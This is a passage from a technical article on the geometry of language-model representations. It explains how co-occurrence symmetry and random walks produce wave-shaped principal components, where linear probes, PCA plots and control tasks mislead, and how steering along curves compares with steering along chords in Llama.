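The formula for $a_n^2$ stays the same. With $\sigma = 1$, the four slowest waves have $k$ of about 2.03, 3.29, 4.91 and 6.36, and they account for 45%, 20%, 9% and 6% of the variance. The slowest wave rises through most of the range and turns back slightly near each end. The next is high in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) derived sine and cosine patterns from an exponential function on an interval.

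### How a probe builds a straight line from waves

A linear probe for $x$ has to combine these waves into the function $f(x) = x$. On a loop cut open at $x = \pm 1$, the combination is the Fourier series of a straight line:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin\pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} - \dots\right)$$

As on the half circle, the cosines get zero weight. The $m$-th sine wave contributes $2/(\pi^2m^2)$ to a total variance of $1/3$, so a probe that uses the $n$ slowest sine waves has

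$$R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{n^2}\right).$$

The table compares this score with the share of the vectors' variance in the same pairs of waves.

| Pairs of waves | Probe $R^2$ | Share of variance, $\sigma = 1$ | Share of variance, $\sigma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 59% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 75% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 82% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 94% | 88% |

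The close match for $\sigma = 1$ is misleading, because both series just happen to shrink roughly as $1/n^2$. Changing $\sigma$ changes the variance shares but not the probe's score, since the probe can multiply a weak wave by a large weight. On this loop the tenth pair holds just 0.6% of the variance, and the probe uses it as effectively as if it held half. An $R^2$ of 0.94 is therefore not a share of the vectors' variance, none of which lies along a straight line because every component is a wave.

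Noise limits this freedom, because a large weight also magnifies the noise in a weak component. Suppose each component carries independent noise with a tenth of the variance of the slowest sine wave. The contribution of a wave with variance $v$ is then multiplied by $v/(v+s)$, where $s$ is the noise variance. With $\sigma = 1$, the best score from ten waves drops from 0.94 to 0.73, and the last seven waves together add only 0.03. A ridge penalty also favours the strong, slow waves. In real activations, a probe can therefore score high only if the waves it needs are strong relative to everything else in the vector.

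A linear probe can decode an open range much more easily than a cut loop. With $\sigma = 1$ and no noise, the slowest sine wave alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.95, and adding the next one raises it to 0.99. The fit is this good even though the slowest wave holds less than half the variance and the curve bends in every direction the model has available. This matches the result for the half circle, but here it follows from an assumption about text.

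Karkada and colleagues prove a general bound for cyclic quantities. If slower waves always have at least as much variance as faster ones, a probe on the first $r$ principal components can leave at most a share of about

$$\frac{12}{\pi^2(r-1)}$$

of the quantity's variance unexplained. For a two-dimensional map, the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt r$. To guarantee an error below 10%, one needs 14 components in one dimension and 145 in two. The difference arises because a wave that runs diagonally across the map helps with neither latitude nor longitude, and most waves are diagonal.

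They tested the bound on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted an unpenalised probe to a random selection of about half the years and varied the number of components. The training error fell with $r$ at the expected rate. The error on held-out years peaked when the number of components equalled the number of training years, because the probe could then fit the training set exactly, including its noise. A ridge penalty removed the peak.

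The proof covers a loop, but years form an open range, so the match in rates is weaker support than it seems. With an exponential $C$, the ideal error on an open range falls roughly as $1/r^3$, much faster than the bound. If the error for real years falls at the slower rate, irregularities in the year vectors are probably part of the reason.

### How well real vectors match

Karkada and colleagues fitted $\sigma$ to the co-occurrence counts and used it to draw the expected curve for the years 1700 to 2020. Any two principal components should trace a Lissajous figure when plotted against each other, and the principal components of the Wikipedia embeddings do. The figures have small kinks at the years of the two World Wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail. When they treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates of the year also traced Lissajous figures.

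Karkada and colleagues computed these embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of the matrix instead of training them with word2vec. The match with the embeddings therefore tests whether real counts have the symmetry and the roughly exponential shape, while the link between counts and vectors rests on the earlier proof. The predictions get the relative amplitudes and the frequencies about right, but the overall scale wrong. The derivation also assumes that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia nearly half are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves survive if the positive and negative parts of the matrix each have the symmetry, and the counts for months and years support this condition.

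In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the analysis of months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. They replaced each pair's entry with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variance among the individual entries. In the first plane, successive months were typically 31 degrees apart, close to the ideal of 30. Over the first four components, the average cosine similarity between a month's real and predicted vectors was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

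Karkada and colleagues also gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Its representations of months and years trace curves like those of the embeddings. This comparison is mostly visual, and PCA gives sine-like components for many smooth sequences, so the general shape of the curves is weak evidence on its own.

Gemma also departs from the theory in two ways. It splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors although they are a century apart. It can also use context to correct for a word's ambiguity, which a fixed word embedding can't do. "May" is also an auxiliary verb, which pulls its fixed vector off the circle, so Karkada and colleagues leave it out when computing the principal components of the embeddings. When they gave Gemma the word alone, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When the prompt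 made clear it was a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer. Co-occurrence counts may explain the circle that Gemma starts from, but not this correction.

### The circle without any pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often the months occur together. They set the matrix entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together only as often as chance predicts. They left the rest of the 25,000-word matrix unchanged and computed embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the original co-occurrence entries.

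Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Suppose each word $i$ has a preferred time of year $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t-t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

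$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i-t_j)\big),$$

where $K$ is the average over the year of the product of the two words' seasonal variations. It depends only on the gap between their preferred times. In this model, translation symmetry is a consequence of seasonality and no longer needs a separate assumption. It also extends to every seasonal word in the vocabulary.

The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion alters only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. The leading patterns therefore barely change. An embedding with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the zeros, but one with 1,000 keeps mainly the patterns that many words share.

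The researchers checked this on tiny vocabularies. They could recover the order of the months from just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without counts for pairs of months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words didn't work. As they added seasonal words, up to 100, the reconstruction error fell as one over the square root of the number of words, which was faster than with random words.

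The experiment implies that a model could learn the circle without seeing a list of months, because texts about snow, harvests and school holidays contain the same information. The circle would also be harder to remove by editing the training data, since no small set of sentences produces it.

Other research applies the same reasoning to different kinds of meaning. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) starts from yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, and derives the parallelograms behind analogies like king and queen. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies it to categories arranged in a tree, where co-occurrence falls quickly as the distance between branches grows. Karkada and colleagues also show that when season and yes-or-no attributes affect the counts independently, they occupy perpendicular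 directions, so the circle stays intact.

### Maps, globes and countries

The formulas for waves require evenly spaced values, and real places are not evenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built a matrix in which the entry for two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres, then computed its patterns numerically. The leading patterns vary slowly across the country, and the later ones divide it into smaller regions. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B all show similar patterns. The researchers chose the matrix's two parameters by eye, though they say the patterns are not sensitive to the choice. They also left out Gemma's first component, which responds mainly to states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia.

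For a square grid of places, the theory gives a sheet that reproduces the middle of the grid accurately but distorts the edges. If two places' co-occurrence depended on their distance around the whole Earth, the sheet would become a closed surface. Storan and colleagues show that the patterns in this case are spherical harmonics, the waves that fit on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly give the coordinates in space of a point on a globe, and the next five vary twice as fast. These five help a linear probe separate the near and far sides, and for evenly spread cities they raise its best $R^2$ for longitude from 0.56 to 0.69.

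Storan and colleagues tested this on stars and constellations rather than cities, reanalysing published vectors for 188 of them from Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model. The first four components consist mostly of the slowest harmonics, and the next four of the second-slowest. Five of the seven models they examined had this order. After a rotation, the average cosine similarity with true positions in the sky was 0.92. However, the similarity between two objects' vectors depends only partly on the angle between the objects in the sky. Averages over 10-degree bins account for 49% of the variance in similarity.

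This structure did not appear in the counts from the 17-million-token Wikipedia sample, but it did appear in the counts from four guides to the night sky, which total 131,000 tokens. Storan and colleagues picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their counts correlated with angular distance. The guides therefore show that some texts contain the pattern, but not how common such texts are.

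We can also use word vectors to estimate how much of the information about real places comes from co-occurrence. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted linear probes to such vectors for the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death. Another set of vectors has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so it doesn't confuse places or people that share a name.

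| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

These scores, which cover only the places and people that have an article vector, show that much of what the probes read is available from co-occurrence alone. Some of the signals are indirect. For example, vectors for places further east are more similar to those for British spellings such as "organising".

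But the results don't look much like a smooth map. Guessing the average latitude of each place's country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96. Within a country, the probe's predictions barely correlate with true latitude for averaged word vectors (0.06 for one common set) and only modestly for Llama-2-7B (0.35). Distance may determine how often US states occur together, but for places around the world, much of the signal seems to come from being in the same country. If neighbouring countries occur together more often than distant ones, a co-occurrence matrix with a block for each country would also have leading patterns that vary slowly across the map. Barenholtz's results favour this combination of country and distance over distance alone.

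### Where the formulas stop applying

GPT-2 puts recent years further apart than earlier ones, whereas translation symmetry in calendar years would space neighbouring years evenly. The symmetry might instead hold on the logarithmic scale that Modell and colleagues found to fit. The years would then be unevenly spaced on that scale, so the formulas would not apply exactly, though slow patterns should still come first.

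The exponential function also conflicts with the condition behind Modell and colleagues' theorem about distance along the curve. For two values a short distance $d$ apart, it gives

$$\|v(x)-v(x+d)\|^2 = 2 - 2e^{-d/\sigma} \approx \frac{2d}{\sigma}.$$

The distance between the vectors grows as the square root of $d$, so vectors two years apart are only 1.41 times as far from each other as vectors one year apart. On a smooth curve they would be nearly twice as far. In the ideal case, the exponential curve has ripples at every scale and infinite length. Keeping only the leading components removes the finest ripples, so the theorem can then apply. The measured length along the curve therefore depends on how many components the researchers keep.

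Gurnee and colleagues propose that ripples in the character-count curve improve resolution. The co-occurrence account instead attributes ripples to how sharply co-occurrence falls with distance, whether or not they are useful to the model. Both explanations could hold, since text statistics could produce ripples that later layers learn to use. But the co-occurrence argument doesn't apply directly to Haiku's character-count curve, because no word stands for "42 characters into this line".

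### Token positions

Learned position vectors raise the same difficulty, because position 57 isn't a word and so has no row in the matrix. But the algebra needs only inner products that depend on distance, whatever their source. If position vectors have such inner products, their principal components must be close to waves.

Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, measured how much of the variation in the inner products between a model's position embeddings depends only on the distance between positions. In ALBERT, this share was higher in versions trained for longer, which also did better on language tasks. In the base model's first layer, position's average effect on attention showed a similar dependence on distance.

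So the symmetry seems to develop during training, plausibly because of how developers prepare the text. If training excerpts begin at arbitrary points in a document, the relation between a token and the one five places earlier is on average the same at position 100 as at position 400. This makes the prediction task nearly symmetric, but it doesn't determine how similar two position vectors should be at a given distance, the way word counts do for the vectors of months.

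Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, show that an even weaker condition is enough. They prove that if the similarity between position vectors changes smoothly from one position to the next, a few low-frequency waves closely reproduce the whole table of similarities. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies account for 95.4% of the table and the ten lowest for 99.7%. The smoothness depends on the training data. A small transformer trained on addition problems lacked it, perhaps because addition requires the model to line up particular digits, which gives neighbouring positions quite different roles. In BLOOM, the structure persisted even when the input was random tokens, so it doesn't come from the text the model is reading.

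Symmetry and smoothness don't explain why GPT-2's position vectors form a helix. When similarity fades exponentially with distance, the slowest wave is always the strongest. But GPT-2's similarities oscillate with distance, and some of ALBERT's strongest waves are fast. If the similarity $C$ oscillates, the eigenvalues $\sum_u C(|u|)\cos ku$ are largest for waves that match the oscillation, so a fast sine and cosine pair can dominate the variance. Together with one slow wave, that pair gives a circle that drifts along an axis, which is roughly GPT-2's helix. Word counts don't determine the oscillation, so its explanation has to come from how it helps attention heads during training.

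## When PCA plots and probe scores mislead

Translation symmetry in text is enough to produce wave-shaped principal components, but PCA also extracts waves from almost any sequence of vectors that changes gradually, even a randomly generated one. An arc or a spiral in a PCA plot of a model's vectors for years might therefore show only that neighbouring years have similar vectors.

### Waves from a random walk

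Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If a point starts at the origin of such a space and takes $n$ steps of length 1, each in a random direction, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is about $|s-t|$.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the principal components of such a walk. If there are many more dimensions than steps, and the walk is long, the point's coordinate on the $k$-th component after $t$ steps is proportional to

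$$\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n},$$

and the component accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first coordinate moves steadily from one extreme to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Plotting one against the other gives a U, and plotting the first against the third gives an S. In three dimensions the path twists like a piece of a spiral.

PCA plots of a high-dimensional random walk are Lissajous figures, like those that Karkada and colleagues found for calendar years. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots closely matched the formula for these curves. The exact distribution of the steps doesn't matter, as long as they average to zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps.

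Geneticists know this problem from PCA maps of human and animal populations. Neighbouring populations have similar gene frequencies, and this alone creates periodic shapes on the maps that are easy to mistake for traces of particular migrations. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation in Population Genetic Data* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) therefore combines PCA with a model of how genetic similarity fades with distance.

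In neuroscience, Shinn described "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA extracts oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or from brief signals that occur at slightly different times.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example of the second case. Every neuron produces the same bell-shaped response $z(t)$ with its own strength $a_i$, but the researchers record the neurons in different sessions, so neuron $i$'s response is shifted by a small time $\tau_i$:

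$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

Without the shifts, the combined response would move back and forth along one line. The shifts add a second component, shaped like the slope of the bell curve, which turns the line into a loop.

### How much of the evidence a random walk reproduces

In GPT-2 small, the first three principal components hold 90% of the variance. Yedidia compared this with the 1% or 2% expected of random vectors, but that comparison assumes that neighbouring positions are unrelated. In a long random walk, the first three components hold 83% of the variance and the first six hold 91%, compared with 95% for the six components of Haiku's character count. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also show that the first components of a finite walk hold more of the variance when each step partly continues the last one. A smooth enough random sequence could therefore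 match the models' figures.

The walk also reproduces linear decodability. A probe can use the direction from the walk's start to its end, which is the sum of all the steps. Because the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, each one moves the point about the same distance along this direction. In the ideal case, position along it predicts the step number with an $R^2$ of 1, although the direction accounts for only half of the walk's variance.

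Holding out data doesn't necessarily help. If the training data include the positions after 56 and 58 steps but not after 57, the probe's output must rise by 2 over those two steps. The smallest weights that achieve this raise it by 1 at each step, so the probe predicts 57 for the held-out position. The same argument applies to a missing block in the middle of the walk, such as a decade.

With fewer dimensions, the steps overlap and the predictions become less exact. By a rough calculation, a random walk of 512 steps in 768 dimensions would give an average error of about 0.7 positions in five-fold cross-validation with scattered held-out rows. Wang and Chen found an error of 1.03 for GPT-2's position vectors. Their regression shows that position can be decoded linearly, but the step number of a random walk can be too, even though the walk encodes nothing.

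### The bend is in the distances

The objection doesn't show that PCA created the bend. If one keeps all the components, PCA only rotates the points, which leaves every distance unchanged. In a walk of 100 steps, the midpoint is about 7.1 from both the start and the end. On a straight line, the start and end would be 14.1 apart, but in the walk they are only 10 apart. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so the U in the plot reflects a real bend.

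The plot makes the walk look much smoother than it is, because it leaves out the later components, which contain the sharp turn at every step. It also shows a regular oscillation that may not appear in any single coordinate of the walk. This second problem matters less for GPT-2, because Scherlis saw the waves in individual coordinates without PCA. The neuroscience example with shifted recordings also doesn't directly apply, because all the coordinates of a model's vector come from the same run.

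So a model's years may still lie on a curve despite the objection. But we can't infer from the plot that the model bends them for a purpose or uses the bend in an algorithm, since a random walk bends only because its steps are independent.

A random walk comes closer to what researchers have found in models if it has to return to its starting point. Its principal components then come in sine and cosine pairs, and the leading pair traces a circle and accounts for 61% of the variance. A ring of months therefore requires little more than gradual change from month to month and similar vectors for December and January.

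In the other variation, each step also pulls the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back to the origin. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that in many dimensions the point settles at a distance of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

from the origin and then wanders around a sphere. The cosine similarity of two positions $u$ steps apart is about $(1-\alpha)^u$. This is the exponential decline that Karkada and colleagues found in the co-occurrence of months, and the nearly constant length resembles what Gibson measured in GPT-2. Neither property is evidence of design, then. The word-count theory goes further than the walk because it takes the rate of decline from the text and explains which values end up close together.

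### Checks beyond the plot

A useful baseline is a smooth random sequence with as many points and dimensions as the real data, in which similarity falls by about as much from one value to the next. Shuffling the order of the values is too easy a test because it destroys all the smoothness, so any gradual sequence would pass, including a random walk.

Distances measured without PCA provide a stronger test. In an open random walk, two positions get farther apart as the number of steps between them grows. But GPT-2's position vectors and Haiku's character-count vectors become less similar and then more similar again as the gap grows. The circle in GPT-2's helix also requires a pair of waves at the same frequency, which an open walk doesn't have. These observations suggest that the helix is more than a generic PCA pattern, but they don't establish its purpose.

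Distances between nearby points also help distinguish a smooth curve from a random walk, because doubling a short gap in token position or time nearly doubles the distance on a smooth curve but not on a random walk. Independent noise can make a smooth curve fail this test, but averaging over many contexts first reduces the noise.

Held-out values should fall in their place on the curve, but testing this requires the full vectors, or at least many more components than the plot shows. In a random walk, a held-out position lies about 0.7 step lengths from the midpoint between its neighbours. A plot of three components would still show it almost exactly on the curve, because the plot omits the components that contain the error.

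The test suggested earlier for release dates, holding out one end of the range, would also detect a random walk. A probe trained on the first 80 steps of a 100-step random walk gives no weight to the directions of the last 20 steps, so it predicts about 80 for all of them. If the encoding were straight, the predictions would keep rising at the right rate.

### Chords and paths

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, prove a theorem about what a linear classifier loses on a curved surface. They study probes that detect demographic attributes such as gender, but the geometry is general. Suppose two groups of vectors are centred on a sphere of radius $\rho$, at a distance $r$ measured along the surface. A linear classifier uses the straight-line distance between the two centres, which is the chord

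$$c = 2\rho\sin\frac{r}{2\rho}.$$

This is never more than $2\rho$, the sphere's diameter, however long the path along the surface. If the spread of each group is small compared with the sphere and the remaining noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the best possible AUC (the chance that the probe ranks a random pair from the two groups correctly) is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

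where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The same chord formula applies to the earlier example of a century spread over half a circle of radius 1. With $\sigma = 1$, a linear classifier can separate the two ends of the century with an AUC of at most 0.92. Straightening the arc would raise the limit to 0.99. With a tenth of the noise, both limits would be practically 1, so a classifier that perfectly separates early years from late ones doesn't show that the years lie on a line.

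Hai and Li checked the formula on artificial spheres, where it matched the measured AUC to within 0.013. They didn't test it quantitatively on language models. Their simulations also help explain why a nonlinear probe may do no better than a linear one. When the noise filled the whole space, neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers recovered almost none of the difference between the chord and the path. Even a method that projected each point onto the true sphere and measured distances along it did no better. The representations could therefore lie on a curve even though nonlinear probes gained little in Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison, because noise can make the bends hard to exploit.

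A low score can mislead too. Hai and Li calculate that if only 30% of texts contain the information a probe is meant to detect, the AUC is at most about 0.755, even when the two groups are perfectly separated. Similarly, if a model places a random 36% of locations perfectly and the rest at the average location, a linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.36. Llama-2 70B scores 0.36 for New York City, where many of the places are obscure. That score could come from an accurate flat map of the places the model has learned, or from a vague map of all of them.

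### Shuffled labels

A control task measures how much of a score the probe could have produced by itself. Researchers replace the true labels with arbitrary ones, usually by shuffling them, and train the same probe again. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. Hai and Li describe such controls as a test of whether a probe's positive result can be trusted.

Suppose a dataset contains 50 different sentences for each year of a century, and every year has sentences in both the training and test data. If the average vectors for the 100 years point in sufficiently different directions, a linear probe can learn an arbitrary number for each year and predict it from new sentences. A high score on the true years would then show only that the vectors distinguish the years, not that they represent their order. If all the sentences for a given year are kept on the same side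 of the split, the score on the arbitrary numbers should fall to zero or below.

The same problem can affect character counts, since thousands of tokens share each count. The control would show how much a probe gains from recognising individual counts. The gain would probably be smaller than in the year example, because Haiku's averages lie mostly in six dimensions and noise would obscure the finer differences a probe needs to give neighbouring counts unrelated labels.

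A control with shuffled labels tests for memorisation, not curvature. A random walk passes it easily: when whole steps are held out, a probe predicts the true step numbers with an $R^2$ near 1 and can't predict shuffled ones. To test for curvature, one can give the probe other smooth targets, such as the square of the year's distance from 1950 or a wave that rises and falls over the century. The probe can read these from a curved encoding but not from a straight one.

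### Searching for everything a weighted sum can read

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, automates this search. Superposition here means that the vector for a song is the sum of a part that depends on its release date and a part that depends on everything else. The method, the Manifold Probe, looks for the functions of the date that a weighted sum of the whole vector predicts best. For vectors $x_i$ with dates $z_i$, it minimises

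$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 + \lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

over the function $f$, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An ordinary linear probe fixes $f(z) = z$. Here $f$ can be any flexible curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last term penalises sharp bends in it. Each further function has to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression then finds the direction $u_k$ in which the vectors move as each function $f_k$ changes, and the estimated manifold is

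$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1f_1(z) + u_2f_2(z) + \dots$$

On a straight encoding, this search finds only the date, because every weighted sum of a point's coordinates is a linear function of the date. On the half circle described at the beginning, the best function is $\sin(\pi t/2)$, which the probe recovers exactly, and the second best is $\cos(\pi t/2)$ minus its mean.

Modell applied the method to Llama-2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets and holding out half of each set. In every layer, the most predictable function of the release date was very close to the date itself. But other functions were also predictable, so the encoding isn't purely straight.

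When rotated into a more interpretable form, the five best functions at layer 16 were bumps over different decades, with held-out $R^2$ scores between 0.34 and 0.44. Rotation leaves the total of the scores nearly unchanged, so if the function closest to the date scores about 0.79, as Gurnee and Tegmark's direct probe did, the other four must average about 0.3. The straight part is therefore the easiest to read, but a fair amount of information can also be read from the bends.

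Adding up a few slow waves also produces a bump, so the bumps don't show that the model has separate features for decades. Modell notes that the functions are determined only up to rotations that combine them in this way.

For places, three functions were considerably more predictable than the rest, whereas a flat map would give only two. The best of them also had a higher $R^2$ than latitude or longitude, but that could happen on a flat map too, because a diagonal axis could be easier to predict than either coordinate. After rotation, many of the 32 best functions were each concentrated on a single state. This fits Barenholtz's finding that probes for location rely heavily on which country a place is in.

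The method assumes that the date is independent of everything else in the vector, which is doubtful here because songs, films and books are unevenly distributed over the decades. A direction that separates films from songs would therefore also predict some function of the date. Similarly, a "Texas" direction counts as part of the map because being in Texas is a function of a place's coordinates. Fitting the probe to songs alone, or to places within one state, would show how much of the curve remains.

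The table summarises what each measure contributes to the question of straightness.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe's $R^2$ | A weighted sum predicts the value on held-out data | That the points lie on a line: a half circle scores 0.986, and a random walk can score nearly 1 |
| Gain from a nonlinear probe | A large, reliable gain means that the encoding isn't straight and evenly spaced | That a small gain means a line, since extra bends, noise or poor fitting can hide the curvature |
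| Share of variance in one direction | A share near 100% means the points lie close to a line | Whether the spacing is even, or whether a low share reflects bending or unrelated content |
| SMDS score | How well some projection of the vectors matches the distances on a chosen shape | The full shape, since a helix can match both a line and a circle |
| Distance along the curve | How the values are spaced and, compared with straight-line distance, how much the curve bends | Any bending without that comparison, or a length independent of noise and the number of components kept |

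## Whether models use the curve: steering along it or straight across

Probes, PCA plots and SMDS scores describe vectors that a model has already computed. To find out whether later layers depend on a curve, researchers have to change the vectors during a run and watch the output, which they call steering. The weekday swaps in Mistral, the noise that Tiblias and colleagues added to dates and the altered character counts in Haiku showed that models use certain directions. But these experiments didn't compare a curved path through those directions with a straight one.

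A direct comparison starts with the vector for one value, say Monday, and replaces it step by step until it becomes the vector for Thursday. One path follows the curve through Tuesday and Wednesday. The other follows the chord, the straight line between the two ends:

$$h(s) = (1-s)\,h_0 + s\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

### One curve, two ways of reading it

If the encoding is a straight line, steering along it is the same as steering straight across, so the output should pass through every value between the start and the end. If the encoding is curved, the straight path leaves the curve, and the output then depends on how later layers process the vector.

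Take the half circle again, with $t$ from $-1$ to $1$, and steer from one end to the other. The chord runs up the vertical axis through the points $(0, y)$. A layer that reads $t$ with the best linear probe gets $8y/\pi^2$, which rises steadily, so the chord works almost as well as the curve. Now suppose that later layers instead score each candidate value $t'$ by the inner product of the current vector with that value's own vector. On the chord the score is

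$$y\,\sin\frac{\pi t'}{2}.$$

The highest-scoring value is $t' = -1$ for every negative $y$ and $t' = 1$ for every positive $y$, so the output stays at one end and then jumps to the other at the midpoint. The same scoring gives the right value at every point on the curve.

Failure when steering along a chord is therefore evidence that the encoding bends and that later layers are sensitive to the bend. If the steering works, the encoding may be straight, or it may be a curve that later layers read through a weighted sum. The distance between the two values also matters, because a chord between distant values passes further from the curve. On a circle of seven weekdays, the midpoint between neighbours lies at 90% of the radius from the centre, while the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies at only 22%.

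Steering in a straight line between two values can also fail when the values don't lie on a curve. If each day of the week had its own unrelated direction, the vector halfway between Monday and Thursday would be an equal mix of the two and would not represent Tuesday or Wednesday.

### Four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran the comparison on simple addition questions. They asked Llama which day comes four days after Monday, which month comes a given number of months after another, which letter comes one or two places after another, and how old Bob is if he is a few years older than Alice. Weekdays and months wrap around, while letters and ages (10 to 100) have two ends. They took the last token's vector at layer 28 of 32, just before the model answers, and averaged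 it over all prompts with the same answer.

To get a curve, they reduced the vectors to 64 principal components and joined the averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces that passes exactly through every point. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. Taking square roots makes ordinary geometry usable, with the distance

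$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\big\|,$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. The weekday outputs form a loop, because Llama puts most of the probability on one day and spreads the rest over its neighbours.

The table shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve, and how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering.

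| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, chord distance | Straying, curve steering | Straying, chord steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations in the first column are weaker evidence than they look. Distance along a path is the sum of the steps between two points, so when the steps are roughly equal, it is roughly proportional to their number. Even for two unrelated random walks with equal steps, these distances would correlate perfectly. The second column is also biased, because chord distances level off for widely separated values and distances along a curve don't.

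Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along the curve with steering along the chord, the straight line between the curve's endpoints. For up to 50 pairs of values per task, they placed 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Steering along the curve moved probability from each value to the next in order. Steering along the chord made it jump between values that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single answer.

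They measured the distance $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$ from each output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on the output curve and summed it over the 50 points. The total for steering along the chord is 2.6 to 3.0 times the total for steering along the curve. In absolute terms, though, the chord does nearly as well as the curve for weekdays. Its total of 0.93 means an average overlap ($\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$) of about 98% with a natural output, compared with 99% for the curve. For ages, the overlap is 76% for the chord and 90% for the curve.

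This measure also does not detect skipped values. An output that switched from a confident "Monday" to a confident "Thursday" would score almost zero, because both lie on the output curve. The evidence for skipping therefore comes from the plots of probabilities. Some skipping would occur even if the days lay on a plain circle. On the chord from Monday to Thursday, the vector points closest to Tuesday or Wednesday for only 29% of the way, compared with two thirds of the way along the arc, and the vector is short throughout that 29%.

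### How fair the comparison is

Apart from the path, the two methods differed in how much of each prompt's vector they changed. Curve steering changed only the 64 components and kept the rest, while chord steering replaced the whole vector, which might have done extra damage. This shouldn't matter for weekdays and letters, because those tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts, so 64 components can hold every difference between the prompts. The chord's disadvantage is about the same in those tasks as in the other two, so replacing the whole vector probably doesn't explain it.

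A more serious objection is that the spline passes through the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so steering along it would produce "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" even if the two vectors had unrelated directions. A stricter test would fit the spline to only every tenth age and check whether steering along it produces the ages in between.

An experiment in the opposite direction partly answers the objection. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started on the chord, could adjust 32 components and did not use any information about the spline, but it still moved towards the activation curve. The $R^2$ values in the table measure how closely each path follows that curve.

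| Task | Path found by the search | Chord |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
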